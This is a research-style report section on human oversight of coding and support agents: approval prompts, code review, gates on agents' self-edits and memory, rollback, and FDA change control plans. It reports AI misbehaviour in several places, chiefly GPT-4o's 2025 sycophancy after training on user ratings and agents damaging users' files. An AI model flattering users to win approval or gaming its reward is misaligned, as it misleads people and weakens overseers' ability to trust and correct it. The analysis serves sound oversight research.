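Even a 0.4% rate of false rejects adds up over a session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, reports that the check blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions in one team's analysis at the software company Gusto. The article treats this as evidence that the check is doing useful work. But Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. If each of those 40 actions has an independent 0.4% chance of being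 wrongly blocked, the share of sessions with at least one false reject is

1 − 0.996⁴⁰ = 15%,

even if the agent never tries anything dangerous. So the 10% doesn't show how many of the blocks at Gusto were right.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

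These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The next table uses Anthropic's two percentages but invents the numbers of sessions.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. This could happen if the safety systems flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, even when the check blocked the attempt. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

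Users also chose which mode to work in. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and verifies each step himself when a session touches live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, regardless of which mode is safer. The experiment with planted commands avoids both problems because the testers and the check judged the same commands. It is stronger evidence that the check catches more of the obvious dangers, though it doesn't show how much harm either method prevents in ordinary work.

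### From approving to interrupting

Before auto mode, experienced users were already moving from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. People with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

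Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent. These users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the product may have stopped using it, so those with 750 sessions aren't necessarily typical of newcomers who will reach that number.

Users interrupt agents mainly for practical reasons that have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, they provided missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help to continue, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A correction might still prevent harm if it comes in time.

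Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The next table lists its most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
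| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A well-designed agent should ask more questions on difficult tasks, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be asking at the right moments. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and an agent can learn to ask for bad reasons, as Cursor's Composer did. A better test would compare how often the agent was wrong when it didn't ask with how often it would have been wrong in the other cases had it not asked.

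People may be less involved on difficult tasks than on easy ones. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Interventions on long tasks

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, though a model judged which tasks had succeeded.

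Agents still often need human help on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looks at tasks that would take a human researcher four to eight hours. More than half of those that agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An intervention may have been a hint about the research rather than a correction of something dangerous. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often tasks failed despite an intervention.

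By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 hours of agent work for every hour of human work. The researchers can't watch all of it, so they have to rely on automatic monitoring, questions from the agents and checks of finished work.

### Damage to files

Incident reports show some of what went wrong after people clicked, which approval data don't record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent products. Some describe actual damage, and others an attack or weakness that could cause it. The researchers identified user review as a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt had appeared but was uninformative (six involved both). The software's safeguards were a factor in 218 reports and the model's own mistakes in 168, so better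 approval alone would leave many of the causes in place.

In the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files, the damage was permanent in 40% of cases. Some of the lost work hadn't yet been saved to version control. Step 2 of auto mode protects such work less because it relies on version control to make edits reviewable. Anthropic later began giving the check the state of the project's version control before commands that could discard unsaved work.

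These reports can't show whether switching prompts off makes damage more likely, because they cover many products over two years and include only problems that somebody made public. A person who lost files after approving a command, for example, may have been too embarrassed to report it. So although auto-approval contributed to 28% of the reported problems, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts, we can't conclude that prompts make no difference.

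The researchers propose delaying approval until people can see the effects of an agent's actions. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's file changes in a temporary area, where the agent can inspect and undo them. The user reviews the remaining changes before they become permanent. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. One review replaces many prompts, but the user still has to read the list of changes carefully. YoloFS also can't take back a sent email, or a secret that someone has allowed the agent to read.

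### Where loop designers put people

Some users now write reusable loops, which are instructions that have an agent repeat a task until a check passes. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 loops from a public catalogue. Eighteen (36%) include human approval, mainly before actions that are destructive or financial, or that affect live systems or outsiders. Only one loop relies mainly on a person to check the result, while 35 rely mainly on a program or a fixed rule. A person has to start 39 of the 50 loops by hand.

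So these designers mostly use people to authorize risky actions and use programs to check whether the work is good. For a learning agent, that makes the program the source of ground truth. A person who approves only the risky steps may never notice that the program is measuring the wrong thing. The evidence is limited because Macedo was the only person who classified the loops, and the written designs Macedo studied don't show how carefully anyone reviews the requests.

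### Review queues for code

When an agent works for hours without interruption, people do much of their work at the end. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that an agent he left running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. had produced three pull requests. Someone can review each pull request before merging it into the main code. Most pull requests change a product rather than the agent, but they are still useful indirect evidence about change gates because reviewers are approving a lasting change rather than a single action.

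*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share of pull requests that got a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

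Together, the two changes would take a team from 11 pull requests a month without human review to 64, almost six times as many. This assumes that the team used to submit 100 a month, with 11% unreviewed, and now submits 200, with 32% unreviewed.

He and colleagues found no matching rise in visible faults. AI-written pull requests were merged at the same rate as others, although they took 22% longer from first commit to completion. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. This is some reassurance that quality didn't collapse, but a flat rate on twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and developers can reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. A larger share of human reviews were approvals with no comment. Like the 97% in Claude Code, this could reflect either better code or less careful reading.

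Automated review doesn't necessarily reduce the load on human reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Developers who were already falling behind may have been more likely to try it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review is useless. In the same survey, 71% said they now paid more attention to matters such as design and intent, and 56% spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. An approver at a change gate also has to check this, because passing tests can't fully establish it.

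### Fast merges and missing reviews

Open-source projects can merge agents' code quickly. In a selected set of agent-written pull requests, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of those merged were merged within six minutes. Those that drew any review or comment, including from bots, took a median of 2.2 hours. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review. On these, contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

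*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI research and development projects from 224 organizations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use got a review from another person, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. A few very active people can distort such averages, and the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A missing review also doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the person who submitted it may have checked the agent's work first.

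The paper reports a much lower review rate, below 30%, for a group it calls fleet operators. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests. Comparing this group with everyone else today would therefore exaggerate the effect of agents on its review rate.

Merge rates vary widely between studies. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which 46.41% of agents' proposed fixes were rejected. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites another in which most pull requests made with Claude Code were merged, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. A merge rate alone therefore overstates what agents can do without help. Research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than human work by the same authors in the same projects.

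### Training on acceptances and rejections

Developers could train on all these decisions without asking anyone to label data. Cursor already does this with code suggestions. Jain reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. The method works for code suggestions because a programmer can usually see at once whether a suggestion is what they wanted.

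Approvals of permission prompts would make much worse ground truth. Cursor's simplified reward averages p − 0.25 for an action accepted with probability p. If people approved a dangerous command 86.4% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, its average reward would be 0.61, compared with 0.72 for a harmless command approved 97% of the time. Training on this reward would slightly favor the harmless command, but would still favor the dangerous one over doing nothing, which has a reward of 0.

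Decisions on pull requests are also unreliable as labels. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which being merged was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. In another study, of 717 closed pull requests by agents, a third of the rejections had no visible reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research showing that many pull requests are rejected because reviewers abandon them or because they duplicate other work. If a developer trains an agent to treat every rejection as a sign of bad code, the agent may learn to avoid good changes that an overloaded reviewer never read.

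## Case reports of change gates: how they were built, where they held and where they failed

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who approve an agent's actions or code. Reports on gates for changes to the agent itself are fewer and newer, and most come from the developers who built the gate. No automatic gate can correctly accept or reject every possible change, but these reports show which mistakes occur in practice and what it takes to notice them.

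### When a change can skip the approver

Wang and Qi built Uniphore's platform around the rule that a change to an agent may go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and someone has measured the verifier and found it strong enough. Otherwise, the platform leaves the change for a person.

Strength is the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same conversations. Suppose the verifier correctly passes a conversations, wrongly passes b, wrongly fails c and correctly fails d. Then

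strength = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

The language-model judge's four counts in the airline test were 30, 4, 8 and 38, so its score was (1,140 − 32) / 1,580, or 0.70. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that passes everything scores 0.

Recoverability has three parts. The first is whether undoing a change needs a new approval from the verifier, which it doesn't if the platform can write back a stored copy. The second, restoration, is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change. The third, the blast radius, is the share of tasks whose outcome differs while the change is live.

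The rule requires both a strong verifier and easy rollback because neither makes up for the lack of the other. Even a strong verifier will sometimes accept a bad change, which becomes permanent if nobody kept the old version. With easy rollback but a weak verifier, the agent would keep adopting bad changes and reverting them.

On Uniphore's platform, edits to instructions, tool definitions and skills can go live automatically. Whoever sets such a rule approves a whole class of edits in advance, as regulators can for some medical devices. New weights need a person's approval. The platform could switch back to the old weights, but it checks new ones with a language-model judge of a kind that failed one of Uniphore's own tests.

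The minimum verifier strength is the least certain part of the rule. Wang and Qi tried to estimate it by having verifiers of different strengths choose among eight versions of the airline agent. When the verdicts were random, the chosen version solved about 7 percentage points fewer held-out tasks than the version a perfect verifier would have picked. But with only 20 held-out tasks, this difference could have been due to chance, and they estimate that a clear answer would take about 220 tasks. Each company therefore has to set its own minimum based on how much harm a bad change would do.

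They also recommend a separate limit on false accepts, because two verifiers of equal strength can make opposite mistakes. To show that it accepts fewer than 5% of bad cases, a verifier has to reject 59 different ones (not the same one 59 times) without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05.

### A gate that gave the same score whatever it saw

Before Uniphore's platform retrains a model, a language-model judge scores the diversity of the training examples from 0 to 1. A low score stops the training. Its instructions are to give higher scores to sets drawn from many starting tasks and lower scores to sets dominated by a few. Uniphore had treated this gate as working because it always returned a score.

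Wang and Qi tested the judge on training sets in which they controlled how far one task dominated. With three starting tasks, the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. It gave the same score when they deleted every mention of dominance from its input, so half of its instructions had no effect.

Nine of 37 configurations produced a constant score in this way, all of them using the smallest of the three judge models, which was the one in production. That model ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that it caused the fault, but the two larger models did respond to dominance on identical inputs. An engineer who tested only the case with six starting tasks would have concluded that the gate worked, because there the production judge's score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as one task became more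 dominant.

A human approver who saw a steady 0.250 would probably have taken it for a consistent judgement. To expose the fault, someone can remove the property that the gate is supposed to measure and check whether the score changes. This took only 40 calls to the model here. Wang and Qi also recommend checking that the settings a gate relies on take effect. Three of theirs did not, including the required output format, which Uniphore's own software dropped from each request without reporting an error.

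They repaired the gate by replacing the general instruction with a numerical rule that caps the score at 0.10 if one task supplies more than half of the examples. The judge stayed within that cap in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 under the old wording. Since the same gate worked in one setup and failed in another, they treat any measurement of a gate's strength as out of date once the judge's model, wording or settings change.

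### What an undo restores

Wang and Qi tested rollback with simulated airline customers. Because the agent doesn't behave identically every time, they first ran it twice unchanged and found the same outcome on 95% of the 20 test tasks. They then changed its instructions and restored the stored copy. The figure was again 95%, so by this measure the rollback undid the change.

They then hid the old instructions and asked the program that writes changes to produce an undo. Its three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The gate also refused all three because they scored slightly lower than the original, although the difference was small enough to be chance. An airline in this position would have been left with the bad change because its gate would have kept rejecting the repairs. The three attempts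 were close rewrites of one another, so they show only that one kind of regenerated undo fails.

Rolling back a change does not undo its effects on customers served while it was live. Wang and Qi tested three accepted changes, one at a time, on all 50 airline tasks. Outcomes differed from the original agent's on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when nothing had changed, so the changes themselves altered the outcome on about 17% of tasks. Across the three changes, 20 successes became failures and 18 failures became successes, so the average success rate hardly moved. An approver who saw only the average would have thought that the changes did almost nothing, so approvers need a list of the tasks that went from success to failure and from failure to success.

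Wang and Qi tested only edits to instructions in these experiments. The platform's treatment of tools, skills and weights follows from the definitions. The customers were simulated, so 17% is not a rate for real passengers. The rule comes from a single platform, and its developers applied it retrospectively.

### One correction at a time

People decide on every change to the user support system at Argonne National Laboratory. Its agent answers questions from supercomputer users, and a second part of the system works out why an answer failed. The documentation may lack the information, the search may have missed it, or the instructions, the model or a tool may be at fault. *AskALCF* describes how experts' corrections improve this diagnosis.

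Experts see the evidence for each diagnosis and either accept the diagnosis or write a correction with their reasons. If nobody answers, the item stays "uncertain" and never counts as agreement. Three scientists labelled a sample of the agent's answers, a fourth settled their disagreements, and the team froze the resulting 150 labels as its reference. The team used 98 labels to develop changes and kept 52 for evaluation, with no conversation split between the two groups.

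A reviewer who notices a recurring error proposes one limited change to the rules or instructions. Before running it, they list the cases that should improve and the cases that should stay the same. The team ships the change only if the first group improves and the second stays stable, and otherwise declines or reverts it.

The team ran 16 trials. Four were for reference, including one of the original system and one of a null edit, which changed an instruction's wording but not its meaning. The team accepted three of the other 12 and rejected nine.

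| Version | Agreement on 98 development cases | Agreement on 52 held-out cases | Total of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| An AI judge may overrule certain diagnoses | 80 | 37 | 117 |
| Better checks on missing information and needless questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules about clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

The null edit shows how much of this could be noise. It altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses were altered in both. The first accepted change is the most convincing because it corrected nine diagnoses without making any others wrong. It also reused stored verdicts, so chance played no part. The other two changes each added three correct diagnoses, fewer than the null edit altered. The main argument for them is that the team had named in advance which cases would improve.

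The rise from 108 to 123 measures how well the system diagnoses failures, not how well it answers users. About two thirds of the reference cases had a label from only one expert, so "agreement with experts" often means agreement with one person.

Most of the rejected changes were meant to steer the AI judge to a different conclusion without giving it new evidence. The team reverted one revision of the judge's instructions after agreement on held-out cases fell from 72% to 66%.

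### A repair with a side effect

The Argonne team also tried to fix the support agent itself, which often asked users for clarification when it already had enough information. They rewrote its instructions and tested the new version on 288 questions with two models. They ran the old instructions twice, for the reason shown in the next table.

| | Old instructions, first run | Old instructions, second run | New instructions |
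|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8: asked a question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: failed to ask when it should have | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6: asked a question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6: failed to ask when it should have | 15 | 17 | 24 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the new instructions removed an estimated 27 questions. Comparison with the first run gives a drop of 44, but 17 of those questions disappeared on the second run, when nobody had changed anything. Developers choose a problem to fix because it showed up in the first run, so some of it will usually go away by itself.

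After the repair, the agent also failed to ask a necessary question in five more cases with one model and seven more with the other. *AskALCF* leaves this trade-off to experts, who would need to know the consequences of a missed question. A supercomputer user may get an answer about the wrong machine, and the airline's customer may end up with a cancelled flight. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software around agents, lists improvement without such regressions among the field's open problems.

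The other repair was a new documentation page about AI coding assistants. When the team placed the page directly in the model's input, the share of relevant facts used in the model's answers rose from 7% to 20%, compared with 6% for an unrelated page of the same size. This test skipped the search step, which may be the harder part. In a wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the model's input were already in the documentation.

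As of November 2026, no change to the documentation had passed the owners' approval and gone live. *AskALCF* is therefore good evidence about how to test and reject changes, but not about what happens after someone approves one.

### Agents that can only propose

A developer can also enforce the gate in the agent's tools. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for companies in foreign trade. Its agent can read skills and propose new ones, but has no tool for writing them. The server stores each proposal and shows the user every file the proposal would change. The user approves that stored copy, so nothing can alter the text between reading and approval. If the skill has changed since the proposal, the server refuses the update. It also keeps one earlier version, so the user can undo the change.

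In the first open-source release, only the user interface enforced this step, so a program that bypassed the interface could presumably have skipped the confirmation. The developers have since moved the check to the server, and 55 automated tests cover it. Those tests show that the agent can't bypass the user's confirmation, but Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate whether users confirm good skills and refuse bad ones.

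Users may have little evidence for deciding whether to approve a skill. The server checks a proposal's form, but the gate relies on the user's confirmation instead of testing whether the skill helps. The system gives each skill a maturity level, from "Emerging" to "Expert", based on how often the agent has used it and how often it succeeded. In the released version, the success rate starts at 100% and never updates automatically, so a skill can become "Expert" just by being used often, even if it fails every time.

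The same assistant has looser rules for changes to memory. A program that reviews finished conversations can write to long-term memory without asking the user. Other developers make a similar distinction, perhaps because a remembered fact seems less risky than a new procedure. But an agent's memory often contains lessons about how to behave, and a wrong lesson can do as much harm as a wrong skill.

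### Harmful lessons that agents write for themselves

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, first let an agent write a lesson after each task and save it directly. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broadly worded lessons did the most damage, and the errors built up as the agent saved more of them.

They then built a gate. Each lesson has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and which program can check that effect. One of their examples would suit the airline. If a customer asks for a round trip and gives both dates, the agent should set the trip type to "round trip" and fill in both dates before it searches. The gate applies the lesson temporarily and runs three kinds of test by default:

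- 8 tasks on which the lesson should help
- 16 tasks chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad
- 16 earlier tasks that the agent already handles correctly

A lesson has to raise the score on the first group by at least 3 points, fail on no more than 5% of the second and cause almost no damage on the third. If a lesson helps but is too broad, the gate can make one attempt to narrow the conditions under which the lesson applies. The second group has 16 tasks, so a single failure exceeds the 5% limit and stops the lesson. A lesson that passes all 16 could still fail on up to about 17% of such tasks.

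In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons and rejected another 101 that had met the threshold for helping on similar tasks. Those 101 failed 22.8% of the tests for excessive breadth, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A gate that tested only for improvement would have accepted both groups, 205 lessons in total.

Overall, 3.6% of the saved lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when Tang and colleagues removed the tests for excessive breadth. These results come from tasks where a program can check success, and no person took part in the decisions. Testing a lesson takes 40 runs with it and 40 without it, so 380 lessons take more than 30,000 runs. A person couldn't do that much checking by hand but could read the 104 accepted lessons and decide whether the programs had tested the right things.

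### Memory edits that wait for approval

Several products let people see changes to memory before they take effect. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that reads an agent's memory together with records of past sessions and writes a reorganized copy. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. The original stays unchanged, so the user can inspect the copy and discard it. Qoder, a coding tool, uses the same design.

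Keeping the original solves the problem of merged entries, which are otherwise hard to separate. But agents on Anthropic's platform also write to memory while they work, and the copy doesn't protect against a bad entry that the agent uses the same day. A reorganized memory may also take a long time to read in full, so a user in a hurry may accept it because it looks tidy.

Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* describes a gate that applies to one memory at a time. The company's coding agent drafts a memory, and the user approves, edits or discards it. Each draft is short enough to read properly. But an agent that drafts ten memories a day adds ten prompts, which can cause approval fatigue like any others.

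OpenClaw, another agent product, describes a trial that could better inform these decisions. The agent answers a question with and without the proposed memory, then reports whether the memory helped. The result can change which candidates the user sees first, but it can't save a memory by itself.

In *Self-Improvement Is Release Engineering*, Floyd argues for showing the reviewer a diff, a list of the exact lines an edit adds and removes. Floyd describes a design in which the agent writes its proposed edits to a separate folder, and no edit reaches the live agent until a person has read it.

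The essay also gives an invented example in which all this isn't enough. An agent proposes to approve small refunds automatically. The reviewer reads the proposed change and tests the rule on last month's cases, where it clears the queue faster and customers are happy the same day. Three weeks later, disputed payments are rising. The rule was easy to read and undo, but the test had measured only speed and same-day satisfaction.

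### A release decision at OpenAI

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April.

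The problem started with the user feedback that served as ground truth. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

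Some invented numbers show how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher when

0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w,

which is true for any w above 0.43. At a weight of 40%, training still favours honesty. At 45%, it favours flattery, although neither the ratings nor the main reward has changed.

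*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's tests before release failed to catch the fault. The company had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers still said that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in a trial had rated it well.

OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased, so the trial added little independent evidence. The testers' doubts were independent of the ratings but vague, and OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the good results. A rule set beforehand could have helped, such as one that delays a release when several testers share a doubt, until somebody has turned that doubt into a test.

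OpenAI could roll back to an earlier version within days, but it could not undo three days of conversations, including any advice that users had already followed.

If OpenAI had held the update back, it would have been hard to show that the decision was right. At any gate, false rejects are much harder to count than false accepts, because a bad release produces complaints and reports, while an unreleased model leaves no record of how it would have behaved with the public.

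### The airline's rule, step by step

The following example takes the rule "confirm before any cancellation" through a gate built from the better parts of these reports. The test results are invented.

Staff have marked 60 cancellations as wrong, and the developer sorts them by cause before proposing a change. In 45 cases, the instructions never told the agent to ask the customer first. In ten, the booking tool cancelled the ticket when the agent requested a price. In the other five, the customer had agreed and the label was wrong. The new rule can fix only the 45. The booking tool needs a separate repair, and the five labels need correcting before they enter any training data.

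Next, the developer writes the change as a diff that adds one line and removes nothing. They also state when the rule applies, what should improve and what might get worse, as in the lessons that Tang and colleagues tested. The platform stores this proposal along with the old instructions. Everyone who later tests or approves the change works from the stored text.

For the held-out test, the developer collects 200 conversations that were not used to write the rule. They include 60 in which the agent cancelled without consent, 60 in which the customer had clearly agreed and the agent rightly didn't ask again, and 80 other requests that the agent handled correctly. The developer runs the new rule on all 200. The developer also runs a null control, in which the only edit is to replace "help the customer" with "assist the customer".

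| | When the developer chose the conversations | With the null edit | With the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled without consent (of 60) | 60 | 51 | 6 |
| Asked a customer who had already agreed (of 60) | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Got another request wrong (of 80) | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The first column contains only zeros and sixties because the developer picked conversations by their outcome. Compared with the null edit, the rule prevents 45 wrongful cancellations, adds 16 needless questions and makes almost no difference to other requests. Without that comparison, the developer would have credited the rule with preventing 54 cancellations and blamed it for five new errors instead of one.

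The 16 needless questions show that the rule is too broad, and it would also make the agent wait for replies after a storm has grounded a whole flight. The developer narrows it to "Before cancelling, ask the customer to confirm, unless they have already done so in this conversation or the airline has cancelled the flight." Because the first 200 conversations influenced this wording, and a good result on them could partly be luck, the developer tests the revised rule on 200 new ones. In these, the agent cancels without consent in 7 of 60 cases and asks needlessly in 4 of 60.

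A named person then decides. At the airline, this could be the head of the refunds desk, who knows the fare rules and didn't write the change. They see the difference, both sets of results and the 11 conversations that still went wrong in those two groups. Reading these takes 22 minutes, at two minutes each. If the approver is on holiday, the proposal waits or expires, because a missing reply doesn't count as approval.

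How much the human approver adds is uncertain, because none of the projects described here measured how often one catches a harmful change. The airline could test the approver by occasionally planting a bad proposal, as it might with permission prompts, but a gate that handles a few changes a week has room for only a few of these. One a month would give 12 results in a year, which is too few to tell an approver who catches half from one who catches three quarters.

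After approval comes a limited release. The new rule applies to 5% of conversations, which at 300 questions a day about cancellation fees means 15 a day. If the rule has a fault that harms one customer in 100, the chance that it appears at least once in the first week is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ = 65%.

Raising this to 95% takes 20 days. By then, the fault will have harmed about three customers, compared with about 60 if the airline had released the rule to everyone. The airline also has to choose measurements that would reveal the harm. Same-day satisfaction can miss it, because a passenger may discover only at the airport that her ticket is gone. Complaints and requests to reinstate a booking arrive later but reflect the harm more directly.

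Before the release, the airline decides what would trigger a rollback, such as three reinstated bookings in a day, and who may order it. Restoring the stored instructions needs no further approval. The platform also marks each conversation with the agent version that handled it, so staff can find the affected passengers and correct their bookings. Staff should also check the agent's memory, because any lessons it saved while the faulty rule was live will remain after the rollback.

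Finally, the platform records every proposal that didn't go live. Uniphore's separates rejections, where the change was worse, from refusals, where a missing measurement or old version made it impossible to tell. The airline's record would contain the first, broader rule with its 16 needless questions, so that nobody proposes it again without knowing why it failed. The record also helps people find a faulty gate. When outdated labels made the gate for credit agents reject the correct change 470 times, each rejection looked reasonable on its own, but anyone reading the list would have seen the same change recurring.

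## Law: who must approve when a learning system changes

An airline can design its own approval process for changes to its customer-service agent, or have none, because the agent is not a medical device and probably doesn't count as high-risk under EU law. For diagnostic software and programs that screen job applicants, the law in the United States and the European Union requires a fresh approval for some changes, but it also lets makers get certain changes approved in advance.

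### Approving a plan instead of each change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a medical device once and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change needs a new submission. This process suits devices that rarely change, such as hip implants, better than software that its maker wants to retrain every month.

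In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a basis in statute in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
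3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

FDA's August 2025 edition is the current one and recommends the same three parts.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it has authorised both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission, but must still review, approve and document each one under its own quality system. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission, because otherwise a maker could win approval for strict tests and relax them later.

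The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes, all within the device's intended use. It will also consider plans that let software install changes automatically, and suggests that makers set firm limits on what such updates can alter.

### A change inside a plan and one outside

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program for intensive care units sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original device.

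The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. On 1,000 recorded emergencies, the original catches 900 and the retrained model 895. Each catches some that the other misses, and they differ on 45 in all. The measured loss is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 0.67, so at the usual 5% level the maker can rule out a loss of more than

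0.5 + 1.645 × 0.67 = 1.6 points.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the new model without asking the FDA. With only 200 emergencies and the same rates, the maker could not rule out a loss of up to 3.0 points, so the model would fail.

Each update is compared with the original device. If each one only had to come within 2 points of the previous one, five updates could together lose 10 points without any of them failing.

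In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model and notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. False alarms and the catch rate are unchanged. The maker wants to advertise the new ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to make a new submission.

A change listed in a plan can also fall outside it if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker has therefore changed its ground truth and needs a new submission.

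### A device that has changed under its plan

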